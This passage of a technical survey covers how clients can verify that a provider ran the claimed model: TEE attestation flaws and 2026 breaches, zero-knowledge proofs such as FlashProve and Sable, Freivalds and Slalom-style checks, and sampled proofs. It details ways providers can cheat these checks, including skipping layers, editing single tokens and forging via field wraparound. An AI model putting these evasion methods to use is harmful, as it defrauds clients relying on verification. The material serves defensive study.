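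Intel advises those who rely on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected, but an ordinary quote doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) therefore links the quote to a second one from a trusted platform module that the cloud company has certified. The client then relies on Intel to vouch for the processor and on the cloud company to vouch for the building. A prototype runs on Google Cloud. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which is to accept only listed processors in known secure locations. Either method would stop a provider from using a stolen key on a server in its own office.

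Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That assumption seems plausible when the company has no stake in the model's reply, but weaker when it also sells the model. Evidence of a machine's location also doesn't rule out access by other people. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access.

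### Genuine attestations that cover too little

Audits of commercial services have found gaps that can be exploited without attacking the hardware. Venice sends encrypted prompts to a gateway in a TEE that Phala operates. The gateway decrypts each prompt and forwards it through a router to a GPU server. The router and the GPU server each have their own attestation, but the client directly checks only the gateway's and relies on the gateway's code to check the other two. Bednar audited this chain in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, after writing a program that encrypts prompts for Venice on the user's machine.

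The gateway ran a development version of dstack, an open-source framework for TEE applications, and built its code at boot from a persistent cache. Its measurement therefore did not identify the exact program. An operator who can alter the cache can change the code without changing the measurement. Bednar also found that the attestation does not reveal whether someone has added a key for remote login with full administrator rights. On Venice's route, the gateway recorded the result of its check on the next machine but did not stop when the check failed.

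Above all, the attested claims did not cover the model weights or the serving software, so the office would have had no evidence of which model compared the toner offers. Bednar still considers the attestation much better evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs.

Even when the measurement covers the right code, that code may have a flaw. Miller recounts that an attacker ran malicious code inside a TEE at NEAR AI between 6 and 8 November 2026. The attacker reached an administrative route in SGLang, the serving program. NEAR had set no password for these routes, and a bug in its own proxy let outside requests through. A boot measurement does not change when someone takes over a running program, so a client who checked it during those days would have believed that the machine ran only the published code.

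Phala's incident in the same month began when security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Miller found that the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. In his view, proper use of the TEE should have stopped the attack. An open-source developer had already reported production traffic passing through software in the bypass mode.

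Venice's encryption scheme sent the key for encrypting the reply outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote that field every time. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers. They could presumably also change an answer and encrypt the new text for the client, unless the client checked a signature on the reply.

An attestation may also come from a different machine than the one that receives the prompt. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and his colleagues tested seven ways of binding attestation to an encrypted web connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine after the client had verified a genuine one. The problem affects Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp. Signed inference records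 offer some protection, because the compromised machine cannot sign with the genuine machine's key unless that key has leaked.

### Checks that clients skip

Attestation can fail because the client's software checks too little. If the software accepts any firmware version, it will accept a report forged with the Fabricked attack from a server that never received AMD's update. The client then wrongly believes that the chip protects the program, even though AMD has already published the flaw and the fix.

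Leaving out the nonce is most dangerous after a break-in. An old quote is normally useless because the matching private key disappears when the virtual machine restarts. But an intruder who copied the key can keep using it with the old quote even after the provider has repaired the server. Without a nonce, the client accepts the old quote and believes it is dealing with a running TEE. Sending a nonce prevents this because the client then requires a new quote for that key, which the intruder can no longer obtain.

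A client that ignores revocation, or uses an old list of revoked certificates, keeps accepting forgeries that other clients reject. Revocation also depends on someone noticing that a key was stolen. An extraction like TEE.fail may leave no public sign, and the server's owner has no reason to report it. Revocation also creates a problem for an auditor who examines the toner purchase a year later, because a record signed with a revoked key may date from before or after the theft. An independent timestamp helps only if someone knows when the theft took place.

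A client also needs an expected measurement to compare with the reported one. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and can calculate the expected measurement. Otherwise the client has to trust the provider about which source code produced the hash. The same problem can occur in software that runs beneath the provider's own. Rezabek and colleagues note that Microsoft Azure once placed a closed-source layer between its hypervisor and the customer's operating system, so outsiders could not rebuild that layer and check its hash.

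A transparency log is a public record of the builds and attestations a service has used, designed so that nobody can remove an entry undetected. If clients accept only builds in the log, a provider cannot give one customer a special version without leaving a public record of it. But the log cannot expose a forged attestation that names an approved build, because the entry looks the same as a genuine one.

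Someone also has to read the logged code, and Miller's review suggests this is the weak point. He found only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, and no bug bounty that covered the providers. Volunteers do much of this reviewing. The company teemoon reviewed every NEAR AI image from July 2026 onwards and reported the missing password in August, but missed both steps the attacker later combined. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's and two by Bednar, missed the flaw in Venice's encryption.

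Clients cannot inspect the chip in the same way. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs for AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit. AMD publishes no documentation of how it protects the root seed, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the protection before they found that the chip blocked reading the seed but not writing to it.

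## How a cryptographic proof covers the tensor computation

To check a cryptographic proof, a client needs the provider's commitment to the weights, the text of the call, and checking software it has reason to trust. The client does not have to trust the chip, its firmware or the people with access to the server room. The provider has to express the forward pass as exact statements about whole numbers and produce evidence for all of them.

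### Whole numbers and fixed weights

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and its arithmetic replaces every result with the remainder after division by p. If p is 101, then 60 + 60 gives 19, and 100 represents −1. Floating-point rounding has no natural counterpart in such a field, so the provider first converts the network into an integer model.

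Sable, Solberg's proof system, stores each weight as an integer from −127 to 127 and the values that pass between layers as 24-bit integers. The scale factors are powers of two and stay outside the sums, so each long sum of products is an exact integer, which Sable rounds only afterwards. A published program converts an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-32B to this format in under four minutes. It chooses many of the scale factors by running the model on 1,024 tokens of technical text.

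The provider then commits to the integer weights by hashing them into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root fixes every value below it. The provider does this once per model, and each later proof refers to the same root.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose the provider claims the following product, where A holds activations (the values a layer receives), B holds weights and C is the result.

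```
    A          B           C
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | × | 7  8 | = | 43  50 |
```

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier test this without multiplying the matrices. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a polynomial that passes through its entries:

a(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k

b(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j

c(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

For instance, c(1, 1) = 50, the bottom-right entry. The rule for multiplying matrices becomes

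c(i, j) = a(i, 0) · b(0, j) + a(i, 1) · b(1, j)

This equation holds for rows and columns 0 and 1. Both sides are linear in i and in j, so the equation also holds at points such as i = 5, which is not a row of the matrix. A test at one random point therefore checks all the entries.

Let p be 101. The verifier picks i = 5 and j = 7 at random. At that point c is 300, which leaves 98, so the provider has to show that the two terms on the right add up to 98. The sum has only two terms, and one round is enough:

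1. The provider sends the polynomial g(k) = a(5, k) · b(k, 7) = (11 + k)(12 + 2k), which is 31 + 34k + 2k² after reduction.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 31 + 67 = 98.
3. The verifier picks k = 9 at random and computes g(9) = 95.
4. The verifier compares this with a(5, 9) · b(9, 7) = 20 · 30 = 600, which also leaves 95, and accepts.

Suppose the provider has changed the bottom-right entry of C from 50 to 51. It then needs a polynomial whose two values add up to the wrong total, which it can get by adding 68 to g.

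| Step | Honest provider | Provider that claims 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of c(5, 7) | 98 | 32 |
| Polynomial sent | 31 + 34k + 2k² | 99 + 34k + 2k² |
| Sum at k = 0 and k = 1 | 98 | 32 |
| Value at k = 9 | 95 | 62 |
| a(5, 9) · b(9, 7) | 95 | 95 |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

The provider could send a better-chosen polynomial, but two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so it would escape detection at the verifier's random k with probability at most 2/101. It could also escape detection earlier if i or j happens to be 0, because the false entry then has no effect. These probabilities are far too high, so real systems use much larger fields. Sable draws these random values from a field with about 2^124 elements.

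A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, one for each binary digit of k. In each round, the provider sends a polynomial in one digit, the verifier sets that digit to a random value, and the polynomial's value there becomes the total to check in the next round.

No verifier needs to be online for this. Both sides compute the "random" choices by hashing everything the provider has sent so far, so the provider cannot know a choice before it has fixed the message that the choice tests. The provider can still try many messages in search of a hash that lets a false proof pass, so each try must have a very small chance of success. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 per try.

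Multiplying two n by n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while the sumcheck adds work proportional to n². So matrix products take comparatively little work to prove, even though they make up most of an ordinary forward pass.

### From the reply back to the committed weights

In the last step of the example, the verifier needs a(5, 9) = 20 and b(9, 7) = 30, but a verifier of a real model does not have the activations or, if the model is closed, the weights. The proof therefore works backward from the reply. It reduces a claim about a layer's output to one claim about the layer's input and another about its weights. The input is the previous layer's output, so the process repeats until it reaches the prompt's tokens, which the verifier knows.

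The provider has to show that each claim about the weights agrees with its commitment, which is called opening the commitment. In the example, it has to show that the committed matrix B gives 30 at k = 9 and j = 7. It can do this by folding. Combining the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) at k = 9 gives −8 · (5, 6) + 9 · (7, 8) = (23, 24). Combining these two numbers at j = 7 gives −6 · 23 + 7 · 24 = 30.

Each fold halves the list. Sable's provider commits to shorter lists along the way, and the verifier checks at 153 random positions that each list follows from the one before. That many positions are enough because the provider must first encode every list with an error-correcting code that doubles its length, and changing a single weight changes more than half of the positions in the encoded list.

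### Rounding, softmax and other steps that are not sums

A network also rounds, normalizes and applies nonlinear functions. Proof systems handle these steps with lookups, in which the provider shows that each value it used appears in a fixed table.

In rounding, for example, the program might have to divide 87 by 16 and round to the nearest integer, which gives 5. A claimed result c is correct if 87 + 8 − 16c is between 0 and 15, which is checked against a table of allowed values. For c = 5 the expression equals 15, which is in the table. For c = 4 it equals 31 and for c = 6 it equals −1, so both are rejected.

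Proving each lookup separately would take too long, so a method called LogUp checks all of them together. If a computation looks up 15 once and 3 twice, the provider reports these counts and shows that

1/(Z − 15) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) = 1/(Z − 15) + 2/(Z − 3)

at a random value of Z. The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one fraction per table entry, multiplied by its count. A lookup of 20 would add 1/(Z − 20) on the left, which no choice of counts for the real entries can match.

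A function's lookup table contains pairs of an input and its correct output, and a random multiplier combines each pair into one number. Sable has tables for SiLU (the curved activation function in Qwen's layers), the inverse square root in normalization, and the exponential and reciprocal in softmax. Softmax turns a row of attention scores into weights that add up to one. The program first subtracts every score from the highest score in the row. If a provider claims too low a maximum, at least one difference is negative, and the lookup fails because the exponential table has no entries for negative inputs. A further check shows that the claimed maximum is one of the actual scores.

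These lookups add up. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion of them, or 26 million per token.

### Why values must not wrap around the prime

The rounding test can accept a wrong result when p is 101. For c = 24, the expression 87 + 8 − 16c equals −289 in ordinary integers, which corresponds to 14 in the finite field because it leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 101. Since 14 is an allowed value, the provider could claim that 87 divided by 16 rounds to 24. A second lookup prevents this by requiring c to be between 0 and 7, a range in which only 5 passes the test.

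Sable's prime is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, slightly over two billion. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, and the sum in softmax can reach 2^30, so there is little room before a sum wraps around the prime. Solberg therefore calculates a bound for every equation in the system. In one test on a small model, Solberg exploited a wrap to forge a scale factor, which changed every token the model generated. Sable rejects this forgery only because of the bound.

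The counts in LogUp can wrap too. If a provider looks up the same false value exactly p times, the fractions for that value add up to p/(Z − 20), which is zero in the field. This could happen in practice, because a 16,384-token proof makes more than 300p lookups. Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and counts each group separately.

A larger prime makes wrapping easier to avoid but slows every operation. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field. The 2024 system zkLLM uses one of about 256 bits, which can hold any intermediate value, but a GPU then needs many ordinary integer operations for each multiplication.

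### Where the time goes

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists large primes as one of four reasons that proofs are slow. GPUs have special circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit matrix products, but provers did not use them until very recently. A proof must also account for every intermediate value, and the provider must encode and hash much of this data to commit to it. If the data does not fit in the GPU's memory, the provider must also move it in and out. In one system for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a single training step allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

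Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the step requiring the most work depends on the proof system and the length of the input. For low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only small matrices added to a fixed model, the work of opening the fixed weights stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. A short request therefore requires almost as much work on the fixed weights as a long one. Earlier GPU studies that they cite suggest that speeding up one step moves the bottleneck to another, for example from sumcheck to the commitments, so faster hardware for a single operation may have limited benefit.

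In Solberg's inference timings, proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens together takes 253 seconds, only 2.74 times as long as proving one, partly because the sequences share the work on the weights. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, takes 398 seconds. Each token attends to all earlier ones, so the work of attention grows with the square of the sequence length. In a slightly earlier version of the prover, the softmax lookups of one layer took 0.12 seconds at 4,096 tokens and 1.25 seconds at 16,384, about ten times as long for four times as many tokens.

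The longest of these proofs commits to about 6 × 10^11 values, too many to fit in the memory of the GPU or the host computer. Sable therefore runs the network forward once to commit to the values, storing only what passes between layers. It then goes backward through the layers and recomputes each layer's values when it needs them.

### FlashProve and Sable

zkLLM showed in 2024 that a proof could cover a language model with 13 billion parameters. It needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on an A100 GPU, plus 986 seconds to commit to the model once. Its proofs hide the weights and take up less than 200 kilobytes. Per parameter and token, Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time, but Solberg attributes part of this gain to a newer GPU and notes that Sable, unlike zkLLM, does not hide the weights.

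Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. It built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only part of the network, and the prover works only on that part. Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, released Sable the same month. Sable covers two dense Qwen models, in which every token uses all the weights, and one mixture of experts. The table gives Sable's figures for the dense Qwen2.5-32B. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security, Infobae and Solberg.

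| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | About 17 billion of 400 billion | All 32.5 billion |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| Text covered | Up to 1,024 tokens | 4,096 to 16,384 tokens in the tests |
| Speed | About 110 tokens per second, 24 requests at a time | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (44 per second) |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 135 to 346 MiB |
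| Time to check | 21 seconds on one CPU thread | 19 to 40 seconds on one CPU core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Overhead | About 72 times per GPU, 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Baseline | vLLM reading the same prompts in FP8 on eight H100s | Solberg's own integer engine on the same GPU |

FlashProve's speed is measured over all the text in the window, most of which may be prompt. Proving a batch of 24 requests takes 223 seconds, so a client would get the proof minutes after the reply. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to Maverick's weights and must repeat this after roughly 16 million requests, because the commitment hides the weights for only a limited number of proofs. According to Infobae, the system handles only mixture-of-experts models and hides the weights but not the architecture.

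The two overheads do not show that Sable needs less computation, because they are measured differently. FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, a widely used serving engine, processing prompts in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Sable's baseline is a slower program that computes the exact integer model, and its time includes generating 16 tokens. When Solberg uses FP8 inference in SGLang as the baseline instead, Sable's overhead rises from 50 to about 90. FlashProve's figure also includes the work of hiding the weights, which Sable does not do, while Sable processes much longer texts.

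Even within Sable, the choice of baseline can change the overhead considerably. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the published overhead at 4,096 tokens is only 17. Solberg's engine generates text slowly with this model, at 201 milliseconds per token, which makes the overhead look small. If the baseline is only the time to process a 4,096-token prompt, the overhead of the same proof is 41.

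Solberg also compares proving time per active parameter and token, which removes the effect of the inference engine but not of the GPU. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on Qwen2.5-32B and 3.36 to 6.27 on its mixture-of-experts model. The two are close when each runs on a model that suits it, but FlashProve is much faster on mixtures of experts.

Other results are harder to compare. Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Maverick. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but its figures come from its own blog post, without peer review, and Infobae reports that it has not published its code. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole generated sequences, but Xia and colleagues list its results only for models of up to 270 million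 parameters, at 86 to 174 tokens per minute.

### The proof is about the integer model

Neither FlashProve nor Sable proves the computation of the floating-point model that providers usually serve. Solberg compared the integer versions of three models with the BF16 originals. In the table, agreement is the share of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where both versions score the same next token highest. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts that text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

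| Model | Agreement | Increase in perplexity | MMLU, BF16 and integer | GSM8K, BF16 and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

On these benchmarks the integer models lose less than two percentage points. They still differ from the originals more than ordinary 8-bit versions do; FP8 agrees with BF16 at about 95% of positions. Some of the differences are in answering style. On GSM8K, the integer Qwen3-32B opened 527 of 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

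For FlashProve, Anthropic reports that the integer and 16-bit models rank different tokens first at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, but gives no benchmark scores. These rates help explain why all 192 floating-point replies in Anthropic's test failed to match. If mismatches occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every position. Ticong notes that the team scored the 192 replies without running the full cryptographic check on them.

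An evaluator who tested the BF16 version has therefore tested a different function from the one the proofs cover. Song considers this a more fundamental objection than the cost. The objection is less serious if the provider serves the integer model to everyone and evaluators test that version, but serving the integer model is slower. With 32 requests at a time, Solberg's engine generates text at 79% of the speed of FP8 in SGLang and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

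Better integer formats can recover some of the accuracy. Giving the attention inputs 12 bits instead of 8 would remove about 37% of Qwen2.5-32B's increase in perplexity, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, choosing better scales removed about half of the increase without adding proving time.

An honest provider may occasionally be unable to produce a proof, because Sable's integer function is undefined when certain values go out of range. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary test text and in 160 sequences designed to trigger them, and found none. Someone who knows the weights might still find one. A client can confirm such a failure by running the integer model, but only if the weights are open. Song argues that when they are closed, the failure itself would also reveal something about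 the hidden computation.

### Which tokens the proof covers

A model generates its reply with one forward pass per token. Once the reply exists, a single pass over the prompt and reply computes the scores at every position, because later tokens do not affect the scores at earlier positions. A proof of that single pass is therefore enough to check every token of the reply.

By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the window and requires it to be the integer model's highest-scoring choice. The main benchmark measured this setting. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, and Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed. However, the optional setting accepts some tokens that did not have the highest score, so it gives the client weaker evidence about each token.

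FlashProve also does not check random sampling, according to Solberg, and it accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter reply. Suppose the purchasing agent's model writes "Take the $430 offer, unless shipping costs extra". The provider could cut the reply after "offer", and the proof would still be valid.

A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the rule for stopping. The last token must be a stop token or fall at the agreed maximum length, and no stop token may appear before it. The proof also covers sampling. The integer model gives each possible token a whole-number weight, and the seed determines a number between zero and the sum of the weights. If two tokens have weights of 3,000 and 1,000, a number below 3,000 selects the first and any other number selects the second. Proving the sampling step added no measurable time.

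Sable hashes the client's number with the prompt, the weight commitment and the sampling settings to get the seed. A provider that dislikes the outcome can still claim a fault and refuse to answer until the client sends a new number. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt.

Sable's verifier must also see the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, so no one can add hidden instructions. But services that keep their system prompt secret can't use Sable. Solberg's timed runs all generated 16 tokens after a much longer prompt. Proving time depends mainly on the total length of prompt and reply, so a longer reply within the same total should take about as long.

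### How far the Lean proofs reach

Anthropic's team used Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical arguments), to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

The Lean verifier is slow, so clients would normally use a separate one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has formally proved that they always will. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also does not promise that its paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code by hand.

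The team did not formally verify the prover, the program that creates the proofs. A faulty prover does not affect soundness, because a sound verifier rejects a false statement no matter which program produced the proof. It could still compromise secrecy, because the prover handles the closed weights, and an error in how it adds randomness could leak them through proofs that pass every check. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights, a problem the current version does not address.

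Sable has written mathematical proofs, but no machine has checked them. Solberg tested the software by altering every message in a proof, one at a time, and confirming that the verifier rejected each altered version. The tests also include forgeries that exploit wrapping, proofs made with the wrong weights, and replies whose tokens do not follow from the seed.

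## Checking only part of the tensor computation

FlashProve and Sable prove every operation in a forward pass, which takes tens of times as much computing as the inference itself. Checking an inference takes far less computing if the verifier has the weights or accepts some chance of failing to detect cheating.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose a GPU returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. In Freivalds' check, the verifier waits until the GPU has fixed C, picks a random vector r, and tests whether

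(rA)B = rC

The verifier multiplies r by A, the resulting vector by B, and r by C, without computing AB. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, this check takes 3 × 4,096² multiplications, or about 50 million. Computing AB would take 4,096³, or about 69 billion, which is roughly 1,365 times as many.

The matrices from the sumcheck example can serve again, with the same remainders after division by 101. Let r be (3, 10).

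| Step | Correct C | C with 51 in place of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| rA | (33, 46) | (33, 46) |
| (rA)B | (487, 566), which leaves (83, 61) | (83, 61) |
| rC | (487, 566), which leaves (83, 61) | (487, 576), which leaves (83, 71) |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

The false entry goes undetected only if the second number in r is 0, which happens with probability 1/101. In general, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, where p is the size of the field, because for any choice of the other numbers in r, only one value of the number that multiplies a wrong entry makes the errors in that column cancel. With a 31-bit prime, this bound is about one in two billion, and checking with a second random vector squares it.

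This works well while the model reads a long prompt, because the GPU then processes many tokens in one matrix product. It doesn't help while the model writes its reply, as Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Maverick*. For each new token, the GPU multiplies a weight matrix by a single vector, which takes about 17 million multiplications at this size. The check would begin by multiplying r by the same matrix, which takes just as many.

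### Slalom and the systems that followed it

In Slalom (2019), a TEE runs the network's non-linear steps, sends the linear layers to an untrusted GPU, and verifies the results. Slalom is an early example of using two kinds of evidence for different parts of one network. Attestation covers the program in the TEE, and a mathematical check covers the GPU's work, so the GPU needs no confidential mode.

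The weights W stay the same between requests, which lets the TEE do the expensive part of Freivalds' check in advance. It picks r, computes s = rW once, and keeps both secret. When the GPU returns y as the product of W and x, the TEE only has to test whether

s · x = r · y

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the check takes 8,192 multiplications. The TEE must keep r secret from the GPU, because a GPU that had r could add an error e for which r · e is zero, and the check would pass. An operator who read r from the TEE's memory with an interposer could add such an error. Merbaum and colleagues also warn that r, a reusable secret, leaks over repeated queries.

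Slalom can also hide the input from the GPU. The TEE adds a random mask u to x, receives W(x + u) from the GPU, and subtracts Wu. Each mask can be used only once, and computing Wu beforehand takes as much work as the multiplication offloaded to the GPU. A later paper, *Slalom at the Carnival*, derives the masks from reusable public data to reduce this work, but Merbaum and colleagues show that one version can leak information about the input.

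Their own system, Maverick, extends the approach to language models with up to 400 billion parameters, and its client does not need a TEE. A server computes the matrix products while the client runs attention, normalization and the activation functions. Public tables replace Slalom's secret. Checking only a few outputs of each product would reduce the client's work, but if the server changes one output in 4,096, a check of 100 random outputs finds it only 2.4% of the time, so Maverick applies an error-correcting code that spreads a single error over many positions. If 20% of the encoded positions are wrong, a check of 100 random positions misses all of them with probability 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion.

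The client computes what those positions should contain from a copy of the weight matrix with the same code applied. Anyone can compute this copy once from the public weights or check somebody else's. The client combines the chosen positions using random multipliers, which adds a chance of error of about one in two billion with Maverick's 31-bit field. The client can make the total chance of error as small as it likes by repeating the check.

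Merbaum and colleagues tested Maverick on a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU, both with a fast network connection. With Qwen3-32B, the computers generated tokens 81 to 270 times faster with Maverick than without it. With the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, which neither could run alone, the laptop reached 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. Converting to integers changed perplexity by at most 0.2%, much less than for Sable's models, because Maverick's client returns to floating point between products. The main practical problem is how much client storage the encoded weights take up.

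A dishonest server has almost no way to cheat, since the client checks the products and computes everything else itself. But the weights must be public. The evidence is also hard to share with others. To check it, the losing toner seller would have to replay the computation from the full prompt, which contains the competing offers.

Maverick has a second mode, which hides the prompt and comes closest to a Slalom for large models. A trusted GPU, for example one in a TEE, sends the matrix products to ordinary GPUs over a fast link. With Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted side takes 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks. MOSAIC, which divides the work the same way, takes 43 milliseconds including its masks. MOSAIC also hides the model from the untrusted GPUs, but it does not verify their results, so a client has no evidence that they are correct.

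### Proving a random sample

A client of a closed model cannot use any of these checks because it does not have the weights. Song's FlashProve-Next, so far only a single-author preprint, keeps the weights hidden and has the provider prove a random sample of the work. The provider serves the reply in ordinary floating point and records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. It commits to this record, and a hash of the commitment determines which blocks it must prove. For each block, the proof shows that the recorded output matches the output recomputed from the recorded inputs, within a calculated rounding tolerance.

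If a cheat corrupts a share s of the work, measured by cost, then k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − s)^k

The default design aims to catch cheats that corrupt at least half the work, so each sample halves the chance of escape. As with other proofs that take their random choices from a hash, though, the provider can change its commitment and try again unseen. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service and wants the total probability of a successful cheat to stay below 2^−40. This requires

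2^64 × (1/2)^k ≤ 2^−40

which gives k = 104. Half of the permitted error is set aside for other ways the proof could fail, which raises k to 105. The provider draws 105 samples from each of three pools, namely the work on the prompt, the work on the reply and the choice of tokens, so a full proof has 315 samples.

The guarantee doesn't cover cheats below the threshold, so Song writes that a provider could corrupt just under half of each pool in every response and still be accepted. This doesn't mean that such a cheat would usually succeed. The formula gives the following values for 105 samples.

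| Share of a pool corrupted | Chance that one attempt passes | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 2 × 10^−31 | 5 × 10^30 |
| 30% | 5 × 10^−17 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 10% | 1.6 × 10^−5 | 64,000 |
| 1% | 35% | 3 |

A provider with 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) attempts could get the 30% cheat through but almost certainly not the 49% one. In SLP, an earlier system that samples only a few blocks, a provider can find a favorable selection in 12.5 milliseconds, according to Song. The client can counter such retries by supplying a random number after the provider has committed. FlashProve-Next has a mode that does this, with 51 samples per pool and a weaker target, but the client must keep the first commitment and refuse to issue a second number for the same reply. Lowering the threshold to 10% also helps, but it takes 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving.

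For the purchasing agent, the smallest cheat may be the most harmful. Suppose a 200-token reply gives the chosen price in one token, and the provider changes it from "430" to "465". Only that token breaks the sampling rule, so 105 samples find it about 41% of the time, and the provider can retry until the samples miss it. Song expressly excludes such edits from the guarantee because the design targets providers that want to save computation.

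Some cheats save computation and still look right block by block. Any weight matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros, so a provider can skip layers, record zeros as the inputs to the missing products, and pass the check on each product. In a test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, skipping half the layers this way saved 38% of the computation, while only 0.011% of the computation counted as wrong. FlashProve-Next now also counts a block as wrong if something that feeds it is wrong, up to three steps back, which exposes this cheat. But a provider could instead set everything from the prompt to zero above an early layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt with only about 4% counted as wrong, in which case roughly one attempt in 73 would pass. The preprint excludes this cheat as exotic, and nobody has measured how much it harms the reply.

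Checking more samples cannot catch a provider that saves computation while keeping its errors within the rounding tolerance. A model gives most earlier tokens very little attention, so a provider can ignore some of them without changing any output by more than rounding would. If it knew exactly which tokens mattered least, a provider could save 52–55% of the computation in a 32,768-token text, or 33–37% if it also had to record one extra number for each attention head and token. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to ignore and would probably save less.

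Tests on about 1.85 million matrix blocks from honest runs of five models produced no false rejections. With PyTorch's default settings, however, honest results on one small model exceeded the tolerance by up to 31 times because the software stored partial sums in 16 bits. Settings that avoid this problem reduce throughput by 1.2–2.7%.

Proving is still slow, even with sampling. In the newer version, with 153 samples, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B takes about 570 seconds, which is 103 times as long as generating the reply. The generation time was measured for a single request on an otherwise idle GPU, so this ratio is not comparable with FlashProve's 72. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies to keep the total proving time manageable, which would give the toner purchase at most a 1% chance of being checked at all.

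*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proposes using limited resources to check the layers where errors affect the output most. In GPT-2, the half of the layers chosen this way accounts for 64.7% of the model's total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. A provider that knows which layers will be checked can cheat in the others, so the auditor must keep the selection secret or accept that some cheating will go undetected. *NanoZK* presents the method as a way to save effort and says that full soundness still requires checking every layer.

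### Fingerprints of a run

A verifier that holds the weights and the full prompt can rerun the model and compare a few internal values. TOPLOC, published in 2025, has the provider record the largest values in the network's last hidden state, which take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The verifier runs the model once over the prompt and finished reply and accepts small differences, so the provider can use a different GPU. DiFR can compare compressed activations in a similar way, or rerun the sampling with the same random seed and check whether the tokens match. According to Song, it detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that in more than 99.9% of random pairs of one quantized and one honest run, the quantized run looks more suspicious. The share of cheats caught at that AUC depends on how many false accusations the verifier will tolerate.

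A matching fingerprint is evidence that someone ran the right model over the text, but that model may not have generated the text. A provider could write the reply with a small model, run the large model once over that reply, and submit a genuine fingerprint. Processing a finished text takes less time than generating it token by token, so the provider would still save money. Rerunning the sampling guards against this, because the small model's tokens will often differ from those the large model would produce with the given seed.

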